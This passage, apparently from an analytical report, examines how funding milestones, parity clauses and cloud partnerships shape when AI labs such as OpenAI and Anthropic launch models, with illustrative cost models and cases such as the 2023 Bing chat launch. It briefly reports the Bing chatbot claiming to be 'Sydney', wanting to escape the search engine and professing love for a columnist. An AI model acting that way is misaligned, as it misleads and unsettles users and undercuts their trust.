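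Amazon also agreed to invest in OpenAI in two stages, with $15 billion at first and another $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions. The Information reported in February 2026 that these could include listing on the stock market or reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Amazon has paid the $35 billion early. OpenAI had not published a prospectus by mid-November, so a listing cannot have triggered the payment. Amazon may have waived the conditions to get its shares sooner, as an investor usually can when conditions exist for its own protection.

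| Investor and lab | Conditional money | What payment depends on | Latest known position | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Up to $10 billion | $100 million in revenue, an informal target | Invested in January 2023 | GeekWire |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Up to $20 billion | Units of computing capacity; number redacted | $5 billion paid by 30 June 2026 | Rijo; EconoTimes |
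| Google and Anthropic | Up to $30 billion | Revenue, if Google chooses; targets redacted | $10 billion still available in November 2026 | Rijo; Zinner |
| AMD and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | Delivery and installation of AMD's chips | $2.5 billion paid in advance | Zinner |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $35 billion | Reportedly a stock market listing or AGI | Paid early | The Information; Darth Sahara |

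None of the known milestones is the launch of a model. The reported AGI condition comes closest, but it concerns what a model can do, and a lab might be able to meet it without selling the model. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements, so a launch condition could still exist in the redacted passages. But the redactions Rijo describes mostly hide numbers, such as the revenue targets and the price of a block of chips, and leave the kind of condition visible, which makes a hidden launch condition less likely. Without those numbers, an outsider cannot tell whether a particular delay could have cost Anthropic a payment.

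### A simple model of the cost

How much pressure a milestone creates depends on how likely a delay is to cause a miss, how much money is at stake, and how easily the lab could raise that money elsewhere:

expected funding cost of delay = (fall in the chance of meeting the milestone) × (size of the tranche) × (share of its value that other money could not replace)

The last factor is zero if another investor would provide the same sum on the same terms. It is roughly 10% if the lab could replace the money only by selling shares for about 10% less, and 100% if nobody else would invest and the lab could not borrow.

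For example, if a delay lowers the chance of meeting the milestone for a $30 billion tranche from 90% to 70%, the lab's expected funding from this investor falls by $6 billion. If only 5% of that funding's value is irreplaceable, the delay has an expected funding cost of $0.3 billion. If half is irreplaceable, the cost is $3 billion. The eight-week delay in the earlier example of compute contracts cost about $1 billion in lost sales, so the milestone could add between a third of that and three times as much.

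But a delay of a few weeks would rarely cause a drop as large as 20 percentage points. Suppose the target is $50 billion in annual revenue, and revenue follows a bell curve around the lab's forecast with a standard deviation of $5 billion, so it lands within $5 billion of the forecast about two times out of three. Suppose also that an eight-week delay lowers expected revenue by $1 billion. The table shows the effect of that delay under four forecasts, again with a $30 billion tranche, half of which is irreplaceable. All the numbers are illustrative.

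| Forecast revenue without delay | Chance of meeting the target on time | Chance after an eight-week delay | Expected funding cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $65 billion | 99.9% | 99.7% | About $0.02 billion |
| $56.4 billion | 90% | 86% | $0.6 billion |
| $50 billion | 50% | 42% | $1.2 billion |
| $40 billion | 2.3% | 1.4% | $0.1 billion |

The pressure is greatest when the lab expects to finish close to the target. A lab that is far ahead can wait and still meet it, and one that is far behind will probably miss the payment either way. The pressure also grows as the deadline approaches and the forecast becomes more certain. If the lab in the third row knew its revenue to within about $1 billion, the same delay would lower its chance of meeting the target from 50% to 16% and cost it about $5 billion. A single large payment with a fixed deadline can therefore affect a release much more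 than several small ones.

The share price can also change the result, because the headline size of a tranche may overstate how much the lab wants it. Google invested its first $10 billion in Anthropic in April, at a valuation of $350 billion. By early June, as Nolan reported, investors valued the company at $965 billion. If a later tranche let Google buy at the April price, it would receive shares worth more than twice what it paid. Anthropic's other shareholders would then be better off if the company missed the milestone and sold the shares to someone else. Google paid the full public price in November, but Anthropic redacted several of the prices in its financing agreements.

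The money could also be harder to replace than the lab expected at signing. If the lab misses a revenue target because customers are leaving, it will have trouble persuading other investors to provide the money. If it misses the target because it chose to test a model for two more months, it can explain this, but investors may struggle to tell the two situations apart. The irreplaceable share should therefore reflect how investors would behave after a miss, when they may be much less generous than at signing.

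### OpenAI in 2022 and Anthropic in late 2026

The model gives very different results for these two cases. In 2022 the $10 billion that Microsoft might invest in OpenAI was a hundred times OpenAI's revenue target and more than three times the $3 billion Microsoft had previously agreed to invest. Few other investors could have provided that much. Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI could not easily have spent another investor's money on another company's computers.

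Suppose that OpenAI could not replace 80% of the value of Microsoft's money, and that it was thinking of delaying a product by a month, at an expected cost of $2 million in sales. If the delay also lowered the chance of Microsoft investing by one percentage point, the expected funding cost would be $80 million, 40 times as much. These figures are invented, but almost any plausible ones would lead to the same conclusion. For a small company waiting for a very large investment, the investor's view of its progress can matter much more than the sales lost to a delay.

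Anthropic was in a far stronger position by late 2026. Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. It also had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so it did not need new investment to pay its current bills.

The stock market offering and the private sale to Google, Microsoft, AMD and four other companies then almost doubled Anthropic's reserves. The underwriters' purchase of extra shares increased the offering from about $81 billion to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion of this (Anthropic, 2026), and existing shareholders who sold stock received the rest. The private sale raised another $26.0 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses. With the $131.9 billion it held at the end of September, it would have about $249 billion, less anything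 it has spent since. That is 3.5 times the $70.7 billion of obligations due in the year after September.

The conditional money still on offer is at most $27.5 billion, only about 11% of Anthropic's cash. Google has $10 billion left to provide, AMD up to $2.5 billion, and Amazon up to $15 billion if it has paid nothing more since June. If a delay lowered the chance of receiving Google's $10 billion by 20 percentage points and Anthropic could not replace 5% of the money, the expected cost would be $100 million, less than Anthropic earned every day in the third quarter.

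Other investors would probably have replaced much of the money even before the offering. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* reported in April that venture capital firms were offering to invest at valuations of $800 billion or more, over twice the valuation Amazon was buying at. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, used Anthropic's expansion to argue that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of the leading labs' computing power. If that is right, partners have more influence by supplying chips and electricity than by investing.

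This could change if sales weakened. Anthropic's cash covers a little over half of what it owes suppliers before the end of 2030, so it needs customers or investors to provide the rest. If revenue stopped growing and investors lost confidence, Anthropic would find it much harder to replace the last $10 billion from Google.

### What research on staged finance has found

Economists have studied staged investment for decades, mostly in start-ups backed by venture capital. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Francesca Cornelli and Oved Yosha, 2003) uses a mathematical model to show how it affects a founder's behaviour. In the model, an investor puts some money into a project, sees an early signal of how it is going, and then decides whether to keep funding it. The founder wants the project to continue even when it is weak, and can spend effort making the signal look better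 without improving the project, which the paper calls window dressing.

Cornelli and Yosha showed that a convertible security can remove this temptation. With an ordinary mix of debt and shares, the founder gains from a flattering signal because it makes the investor less likely to stop the project. A convertible security lets the investor exchange debt for shares when the prospects look good, so a flattering signal also makes the investor more likely to convert and take a larger part of the profits. If the investor sets the terms correctly, the founder no longer gains from window dressing.

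A lab could engage in window dressing by releasing a model early to lift one quarter's revenue, if this earned money before the deadline at the expense of later sales or safety. Amazon's first $8 billion for Anthropic took the form of convertible notes, which resemble the remedy that the economic model recommends. Whether they work as that remedy depends on when Amazon can convert them and at what price, and Anthropic redacted several of the conversion prices. Much of the debt also turned into shares during funding rounds and the public offering, so the notes may now have little effect on the founders' decisions.

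The article is also purely theoretical and has no data on how often founders engage in window dressing. In its model, window dressing harms only the investor and the founder. An AI model that a lab releases with too little testing can also harm users and other people, and no security that divides profits between an investor and a lab accounts for that harm.

Drug development offers some evidence on what companies do in practice. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein (2004) studied 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002, comparing established companies with smaller ones that had not yet brought a drug to market. A new drug goes through small safety trials in phase I, early tests of whether it works in phase II, and large trials in phase III before regulators decide whether to approve it. At each step, the company decides whether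 to continue.

The small companies were more likely to move a drug from phase I to phase II, but their drugs then had clearly worse phase II results and were less likely to reach phase III or win approval. The small companies had apparently continued with weak drugs that a large company would have dropped. Guedj and Scharfstein attribute this to managers who did not want to abandon their company's only promising product. An established company could move its money and staff to another drug.

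The study also found that the pattern was stronger among small companies with large cash reserves, which suggests that they were not rushing to impress investors before their money ran out. Cash let managers continue with a drug that they should have given up. The funding-cost model predicts that a rich lab feels less pressure from a milestone, which is probably right. But the lab will not necessarily be more careful, because its managers may have other reasons to press ahead.

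The comparison with AI labs is loose. The study compared small companies with large ones and did not test what happens when an investor adds or removes a milestone. A frontier lab has several models on sale and others in training, so in this respect it is more like an established drug company than a small one. A drug that enters phase II also goes through further testing before anyone can buy it, whereas a model that is released has little testing left before the public uses it. Drug regulators kept most of the weak drugs off the market, and few AI models face an equivalent barrier.

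### Ordinary protection for investors

Investors often pay in stages when they cannot easily judge a company in advance. Paul Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, examined 794 companies backed by venture capital. Investors checked more often on companies that had few physical assets to sell after a failure and spent heavily on research. This is what one would expect if staging exists to limit losses, since an investor that pays everything at once has no simple way to pull out if the business does badly.

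Contracts with explicit conditions are also common. In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg (2003) read the contracts for 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies and found that investors' shares of the profits and their control rights often depended on measurable financial and non-financial results. Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity units therefore do not suggest a plan to control releases. A company about to commit $30 billion to a fast-growing business would want some such protection even if it did not care when the next model came out.

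However, a funding milestone gives a lab a reason to launch sooner even if the investor did not intend it to. Microsoft may have wanted only some reassurance that OpenAI could become a business, but its target became the goal that OpenAI's employees talked about most. In the model, a delay costs the lab the same amount of funding whether the investor chose the milestone to protect itself or to speed up a launch.

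A revenue target gives a lab much more freedom than a launch date would. The lab can raise prices, hire salespeople, open a new sales channel or build a better product around an existing model. OpenAI chose to hire more sales staff in 2022, and ChatGPT ran on technology that already existed. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026. Nolan attributes much of the recent growth in customers to Claude Code, a tool for programmers, and to demand from businesses. But Anthropic also released new models in those months, and better models gave programmers more reason to use Claude Code, so the growth does not show how much Anthropic would have earned with its older models.

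A new release does not guarantee more revenue, either. Mowshowitz partly blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 on models that were recent releases. If he is right, a lab trying to reach a revenue milestone needs models that customers prefer to a rival's, and launching one before it is ready may not help.

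## Rights to sell new models and to receive them on time

The contracts for selling the labs' models come much closer to setting launch dates than the known funding milestones do. FTC staff found that at least one partnership effectively barred the lab from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud. OpenAI has also agreed to ship its products first on Azure, under terms that took effect in April 2026.

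### What each right lets a partner do

A licence lets a partner use the lab's technology, for example by building a model into its own software. The partner then decides when to release that software, as Microsoft did with its search engine Bing in 2023. Several partnerships in the FTC study gave the hyperscaler access to core technology, sometimes with the right to test or sell it. In November 2023 Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation". A licence that covers every model the lab finishes, rather than only those it releases, could let the partner launch a model the lab wants to hold back.

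Exclusivity gives one partner the sole right to supply a lab's computing or to sell its model. It mostly affects where customers can get a model rather than when it is released. But if only one cloud may run the model, a shortage of chips there can delay the launch for everyone.

A parity clause directly affects the release date because it requires the lab to offer a model through its partner's cloud at the same time, and at the same quality, as through its own service.

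A revenue share gives the partner a percentage of what the lab earns, in some partnerships reportedly including sales through the lab's own API. It gives the partner no say over a release, but it changes the partner's incentives. A hyperscaler that earns nothing from the lab's direct sales has good reason to insist on having the model in its own marketplace. If it gets a share of those sales, it can care less about where customers buy the model and still want an early launch.

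### The "core ask"

An internal document from one hyperscaler lists the kinds of equal treatment it had sought from a lab. Its "core ask" was to offer new models and updates "at the same time as they do". The list also covered features, customer support, terms of service, prices and marketing. The hyperscaler also sought parity in what the lab's salespeople were paid, presumably so that they would not steer customers away from the hyperscaler's cloud.

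This is good evidence that a partner asked for influence over launch dates, though through a general rule rather than for a particular launch. The word "sought" leaves open whether the lab agreed. FTC staff separately concluded that at least one partnership effectively contained such a requirement. Its terms also prevented the lab from keeping substantially better models on its own API to attract customers. Staff did not name the lab or the partner, or quote the clause.

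Launch dates from that period suggest the rule was not universal. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Microsoft began offering it on Azure a week later. Anthropic sold Claude 3 Opus, then its strongest model, through its own API about six weeks before Amazon added it to Bedrock in April 2024. A strict parity clause would have prevented both delays. The clause in the FTC study may have been agreed after these launches, or it may have been part of Google's partnership with Anthropic. It may have covered only some models, or the partner may have chosen not to enforce it.

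It is not publicly known whether a parity clause binds Anthropic today. Rijo lists the 33 exhibits in Anthropic's October filing, which include financing agreements with Amazon and Google but no contract for selling Claude through their marketplaces. US securities rules let a company leave out ordinary sales contracts unless its business depends substantially on them, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

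### How parity changes a launch date

Under a parity clause, a lab can launch only when both it and its partner are ready:

launch date = the later of (date the lab is ready, date the partner's cloud is ready)

Suppose the lab finishes its tests in week 4 and the partner's cloud will be ready in week 6. Without a parity clause, the lab could start selling the model through its own API in week 4, and the partner could follow two weeks later. With the clause, both must wait until week 6. If the partner is ready in week 4 and the lab in week 6, the clause has no effect, because the lab would have launched in week 6 anyway.

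A cloud provider can take longer than the lab to release a model because of routine engineering work. Its engineers have to make the model run on the provider's own chips and in several regions, and connect it to the security tools that business customers expect. Microsoft, for instance, advertises private networking and content filtering for the OpenAI models on Azure. In the earlier example of a new model that adds $18 million a day to Anthropic's revenue, Anthropic would forgo about $250 million by waiting two weeks for a partner.

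The partner would also lose sales during those two weeks, which gives it a reason to hurry, though less of one if the new model competes with one of its own. A carefully written clause would therefore limit how long the lab has to wait, but the FTC study does not reveal whether the clause staff found did so.

Delays become more likely if a lab has promised parity to several clouds. If each of three clouds has an 80% chance of being ready on the planned date, and their problems are unrelated, the chance that all three are ready is 51%. Some agreements in the FTC study required parity with other cloud partners as well as with the lab's own products, so a lab with such terms could not easily launch first on the clouds that were ready.

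A parity clause cannot by itself make a lab launch early. If a test reveals a serious fault in week 5, the lab can postpone the release on every channel without breaking the clause. If the partner needs two more weeks to get ready, the lab can also use that time for more safety tests without losing sales.

Preparations for the launch are more likely to put pressure on the lab to keep to a date. For a joint launch in week 6, the partner needs the model, or at least its technical details, some weeks earlier, when the lab may still be testing it. The partner also reserves chips and briefs its salespeople for that week. The lab can still postpone, but it would have to explain the decision to a company that supplies its computing power, and a late postponement would waste the partner's work.

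### Limited and staged releases

Labs sometimes release a model to some customers before others. For example, a lab might want to give a model that is good at finding software flaws to 50 security companies for a month, so they can repair their systems before attackers get access to the model. Parity may or may not apply to such a release, depending on the wording of the contract. A clause covering models that are "generally available" would leave the lab free to choose its 50 companies, but one covering models offered to "any customer" could entitle the partner to offer the model on the same day, perhaps to companies the lab had not chosen.

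The rule on quality causes a similar problem, because a lab that had to offer equally good models everywhere from the start could not use its own service as a trial. A lab may prefer to release a model there first, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model quickly, because it usually sees less of what happens elsewhere. In December 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers could run Claude inside their own data centres, which keeps sensitive work under their control. Customers in regulated industries want this privacy, but it probably also makes misuse harder for Anthropic to notice.

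In either case the lab could ask its partner for an exception. The partner may well agree, particularly if the risk is obvious, since a harmful launch would damage its own reputation. But the lab would then have to negotiate who gets access and for how long, which it could otherwise have decided alone.

### Microsoft's rights from 2019 to 2025

Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's models were initially broad and have since narrowed. In 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling technology developed before AGI. In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3, but OpenAI continued to sell access to the model through its own API.

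The January 2023 agreement extended the arrangement. Azure would run all of OpenAI's work, including its research, products and API. So OpenAI could choose when to launch a model, but it needed capacity from Microsoft to serve it.

Microsoft gave up part of this control in January 2025. OpenAI could use other clouds for new capacity if it first gave Microsoft the chance to supply that capacity. OpenAI's API remained exclusive to Azure.

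On 28 October 2025, alongside Microsoft's approval of OpenAI's restructuring, the two companies announced that Microsoft had given up this right of first refusal too. OpenAI could now develop some products with other companies. Any API products developed this way had to run on Azure, but the rest could run on any cloud. OpenAI could also serve US national security customers through any cloud, and release models with downloadable weights if the models met certain capability criteria. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now ran until 2032.

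Under that agreement, Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's research, including models intended only for internal use, until 2030 or the arrival of AGI, whichever came first. These rights did not necessarily allow Microsoft to sell an unreleased model, but OpenAI could no longer assume that Microsoft would have no access to one.

| Agreement | Microsoft's licence | Exclusivity | Revenue shares | Effect of AGI |
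| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | Technology developed before AGI | All cloud computing | – | Licence would not cover it |
| January 2023 | Technology developed before AGI | All cloud computing, including the API | Each company paid the other | Licence would not cover it |
| October 2025 | Models and products until 2032, including after AGI | API only | Each company paid the other | Would end exclusivity and the payments to Microsoft |
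| April 2026 | Models and products until 2032, non-exclusive | None; products ship first on Azure | OpenAI pays Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap | None on the payments |

### The terms now in force

The current terms date from 27 April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner, and each product comes to Azure first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support" what the product needs.

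OpenAI's promise to ship first on Azure could affect timing more than parity would, depending on what "ship" means. Suppose OpenAI is ready in week 4, Amazon's cloud in week 5 and Microsoft's marketplace in week 6. If running a model on Azure for OpenAI's own customers counts as shipping, OpenAI can launch in week 4 and Amazon can follow in week 5. If the model has to be in Microsoft's marketplace, Amazon must wait until at least week 6, and OpenAI's own launch might be delayed too.

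The exception also applies only if Microsoft is both unable to support the product and chooses not to. Read literally, this means OpenAI would have to wait if Microsoft was not ready but still intended to support the product. However, the announcement is a summary, and the contract may contain a deadline or a more precise definition.

Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, so OpenAI appears to earn nothing directly when Microsoft sells a model under its licence. OpenAI would rather sell to those customers itself, which gives it an interest in keeping Azure's head start as short as possible. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* points out that Microsoft now profits mainly as a major shareholder in OpenAI.

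OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its sales as before, reportedly 20%, until 2030 or until the payments reach a total cap. The cap gives Microsoft less reason to want fast launches. If the payments would reach the cap before 2030 even with a two-month launch delay, the delay would postpone some of Microsoft's income without reducing the total. Otherwise, Microsoft would lose its percentage of any sales OpenAI lost because of the delay. The companies did not publish the cap, so outsiders cannot tell which is more likely.

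### The AGI clause

From 2019, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would then have rights only to earlier technology. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the clause let its board withhold the most powerful systems from a commercial partner, however much that partner had invested.

The clause gave OpenAI leverage over Microsoft, which it rarely has. The board could have stopped Microsoft from selling OpenAI's best model by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. That possibility alone might have made Microsoft more accommodating in negotiations. The clause also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the claim, and neither reason depended on whether the model was ready for the public.

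In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have reached AGI only when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. This made it much harder for OpenAI to declare AGI early, and it meant OpenAI would have had to show that a system could earn a great deal of money before withholding it from Microsoft.

The October 2025 agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so OpenAI's board no longer had the final decision. Microsoft's licence also covered models developed after AGI, subject to safety guardrails, so a declaration could no longer end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's products.

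A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. By October 2026, OpenAI was earning nearly $50 billion a year, so if Microsoft's share was 20% of all revenue, it would have been about $10 billion a year. OpenAI therefore still had a strong reason to seek a declaration, but it now had to convince the panel.

That reason disappeared in April 2026. The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft no longer has any exclusive rights that AGI could end. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the change was abrupt, since the companies had jointly stated only two months earlier that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. He read the new wording as the end of the clause, as did Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft for its business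 customers.

Now that the clause has ended, OpenAI no longer gains financially by exaggerating what a model can do, and a dispute about AGI is much less likely to delay a launch on Azure. But OpenAI's board has lost a contractual way to keep an exceptionally powerful product from the company's largest partner. If OpenAI considers a model too dangerous to sell widely, it probably has to rely on safety terms in the licence, or not turn the model into a product at all.

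### Amazon becomes a seller of OpenAI's models

Before 2026, the only OpenAI models Amazon sold were those with weights that anyone could download, which it added to Bedrock in August 2025. In a February 2026 deal, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

The deal tested the limits of Microsoft's exclusive rights. Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" access to OpenAI's models, in which the model keeps nothing between requests, so the customer's software has to send everything it needs each time. Amazon would sell a service for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks and have to remember their earlier work. Although the two services did not formally overlap, a business could now use an OpenAI model through Amazon, and Microsoft's right to sell stateless access would lose value as more customers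 turned to agents.

Microsoft made "some noises" about disputing the deal but didn't go to court, according to Directions on Microsoft. Two months later it gave up exclusivity altogether. The timing suggests that Amazon's entry contributed, since OpenAI now had another partner with tens of billions of dollars to offer and a strong interest in selling OpenAI's models. But OpenAI had been loosening the arrangement since January 2025, and in return for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue and no longer risked losing its payments from OpenAI if AGI was declared.

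With two sellers, OpenAI has more choice over how it releases a model. If Azure is short of capacity or Microsoft makes unwelcome demands, Amazon can serve some customers. OpenAI's promise to ship first on Azure limits this choice, because Amazon can offer a new product early only if the exception applies.

### Influence through the sales channel

A partner can have leverage over a lab's sales even if no contract mentions launch dates. Marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. The share from Amazon and Google was 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to Reuters figures from a draft of the prospectus, which 龙 relays in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. In *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, McEachran (2026) gives the 48% as the share for the first nine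 months of 2026, not the first six. In either case, the share has barely risen since 2025.

The 48% slightly overstates how much these sales contribute to Anthropic's revenue, because it includes the clouds' fees, which are counted as a marketing cost. In 2025 Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million on sales of $2.16 billion, or 16 cents per dollar. At the same fee rate, marketplaces would have supplied about 44% of Anthropic's revenue after fees in the first half of 2026.

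Marketplace sales came to about $7.8 billion in those six months, which is still a large amount to earn through companies with competing products. Amazon and Google also collect customers' payments before passing them on. At the end of 2025, they were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. Anthropic warned investors that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which might influence how they allocate computing power and how strongly they promote Claude. Neither Amazon nor Google is known to have used the information this way.

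A hyperscaler might promote a lab's models less if it received them late. Suppose that Amazon handled half of Anthropic's marketplace sales, or about $650 million a month, and that weaker promotion reduced that amount by 10%, or $65 million a month. Anthropic would take almost four months to lose the $250 million that waiting two weeks for Amazon cost in the parity example. It could reasonably launch without Amazon, unless it expected the dispute to last or to affect its supply of chips. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are similar, a partner would probably have to threaten more than slightly weaker promotion to change a launch date.

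A lab may also put its partner's cloud first because its customers buy there. One company in the FTC study reported that a lab intended to prioritise marketplaces over its own services. Large businesses often already have security approval and a spending commitment with a cloud provider, so buying a model there is easier. If half of a lab's customers are waiting on those platforms, a launch that leaves them out is worth much less to the lab, even if the lab is free to go ahead.

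### Selling through three competing clouds

This dependence is less of a concern for Anthropic because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude. Anthropic also contracts directly with the customer and pays the cloud a fee, according to prospectus passages quoted in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). If Amazon demanded an unreasonable launch date, Anthropic could offer the model through Google and Microsoft and invite Amazon's customers to switch, leaving Amazon as the only large cloud without the newest Claude. Hyperscalers seem to take this risk seriously, and some in the FTC study stressed the importance of having "the most capable models in the world" on their platforms.

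The strength of this answer depends on how easily customers can switch sellers. A programmer who sends requests to a model over the internet can switch fairly quickly, but a bank that runs Claude in its own data centre on Amazon's equipment, or has built agents around Bedrock, would need much longer. Anthropic also relies on Amazon for computing capacity, so it could not treat a dispute over sales as separate from that relationship.

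Competition between cloud companies helps a lab refuse demands for early access much more than demands for same-day access. If Amazon asked for a month's head start, Google and Microsoft would object, and Anthropic could use their objections to refuse. All three would benefit from receiving each new model on the day Anthropic starts selling it, so Anthropic cannot use one company's objections to refuse another's demand for same-day access. A lab that sells through three clouds is therefore well protected against having to favour one of them, but it may have to prepare every major launch for all three at once.

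## What partners asked for and what they launched themselves

A partner can ask a lab to launch something sooner, or it can build the lab's model into its own product and choose the launch date. Microsoft did both in the winter of 2022–23. Its request to OpenAI was mild and concerned a chatbot that was already public. But its own products gave people access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, before OpenAI released it.

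Much less is public about Amazon and Google. The clearest episode involving either company was in June 2026, when a warning from Amazon preceded a government order that took a new Anthropic model offline.

| Date | What the partner did | Effect on timing | Effect on safety testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probably late 2022 | Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India | Some users had GPT-4 before its release | Microsoft skipped a joint safety review |
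| January 2023 | Nadella told Altman he wanted ChatGPT subscriptions soon | None visible | None known |
| February 2023 | Microsoft launched Bing chat on an early GPT-4 | The public had GPT-4 five weeks before OpenAI released it | Microsoft reportedly went ahead despite OpenAI's warnings |
| June 2026 | Amazon told Anthropic and the US government about a flaw in Claude Fable 5 | The government's order took the model offline | Amazon's own testing found the flaw |

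### Nadella's messages about ChatGPT subscriptions

In mid-January 2023, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman replied that he hoped to be ready by the end of January but could be flexible after that. He wrote that the only real reason to rush was that OpenAI was "so out of capacity" and users were having a bad experience. He asked whether Nadella had a preference, and Nadella answered, "Overall getting this in place sooner is best."

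Two weeks later Nadella asked how many subscribers ChatGPT had gained. Altman said that legal issues had delayed charging but that it should start the following week. ChatGPT Plus went on sale on 1 February at $20 a month.

The messages, which GeekWire found among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit, are unusually good evidence because they record OpenAI's plan before Nadella gave his opinion. OpenAI was aiming for the end of January and launched on 1 February, so there is no sign that he brought the date forward. He may have discouraged a later date, since Altman had offered to be flexible. But OpenAI already wanted to relieve the strain on its computers and might have launched just as soon without him.

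GeekWire says Microsoft pushed OpenAI to make money from ChatGPT's success. The messages it quotes are somewhat milder. In them, Nadella asks two questions and states a preference when Altman invites one. However, GeekWire quotes only part of Nadella's reply. Microsoft was also about to complete its $10 billion investment, and a lab waiting for that much money might take even a mild preference seriously.

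Nadella probably cared more about whether people would pay for ChatGPT at all than about the subscription fees. OpenAI's $100 million revenue target had already shown that Microsoft wanted a business as well as research. If 1% of ChatGPT's 6 million daily users had subscribed immediately, they would have paid $1.2 million a month, so a two-week delay would have cost OpenAI about $600,000, which can hardly have mattered to Microsoft.

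Nothing in the messages suggests that OpenAI shortened a safety test. The chatbot was already public, so the exchange is weak evidence of how Nadella would have reacted if Altman had wanted two more months to test a new model.

### The launch of Bing chat

On 7 February 2023, six days after OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft announced a version of its search engine Bing with a built-in chatbot that could summarise web pages and write poems or letters. In April, Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the new Bing used GPT-4, along with other technology from both companies. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 under its own name until 14 March.

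OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased model, but Microsoft went ahead, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023). The report also describes tension over ChatGPT, which OpenAI began testing in public after giving Microsoft only a few weeks' notice. Some Microsoft employees worried that it would overshadow the new Bing, while others thought Microsoft could learn from how people used ChatGPT.

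Microsoft also wanted to catch up with Google, which dominated web search. In a 2019 memo asking Microsoft's board to approve the first investment in OpenAI, Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead in AI and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results, GeekWire reported from the trial. A conversational search engine was a rare chance to take users from Google, which gave Microsoft its own reason to hurry, whatever OpenAI advised.

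The evidence that OpenAI objected is weaker than the evidence for Nadella's texts. It comes from a newspaper report, and no message or testimony about the warning is as well known. A warning about risks is also milder than a request to postpone the launch, and OpenAI is not known to have proposed a later date. Altman showed OpenAI's public support for the product by appearing at Microsoft's launch event, although he could have done so after losing an argument in private.

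Within days, Bing was giving inaccurate and biased answers, and in long conversations it could become very strange. A two-hour conversation with it left the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose "deeply unsettled", according to *ChatGPT, Bing, OpenAI and Microsoft race to reassure public* (Mollman, 2023). According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot produced messages saying that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him.

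Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns, each made up of one user message and one reply. This was a sensible quick fix because the worst answers tended to come late in long conversations. Microsoft had also opened the preview to a limited group, so fewer people saw such answers while its engineers worked on the problem.

Longer testing might have revealed the fault before the launch. Microsoft had tested the chatbot on users in India in November 2022, and some had complained about similar behaviour, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models", and that the results had helped shape the new Bing. If Microsoft was learning from its tests in India, it either missed the November complaints or judged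 them not serious enough to delay the launch.

The launch also came before OpenAI had finished preparing its own version. GPT-4 completed its main training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent about six months refining it with human feedback, partly to make harmful answers less common. A partner that receives a model early may get a version without all of this refinement, and has to repeat some of it or do without. Bing's version may have lacked some of it, but Microsoft also added its own instructions and connected the model to live search results, and either change could have caused problems.

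Bing chat did less harm than its reputation might suggest. It gave wrong, offensive or disturbing answers, but the five-turn limit quickly reduced the worst of them. Despite Microsoft's early start, the new Bing had not come close to ChatGPT's popularity by June 2023.

### The Deployment Safety Board

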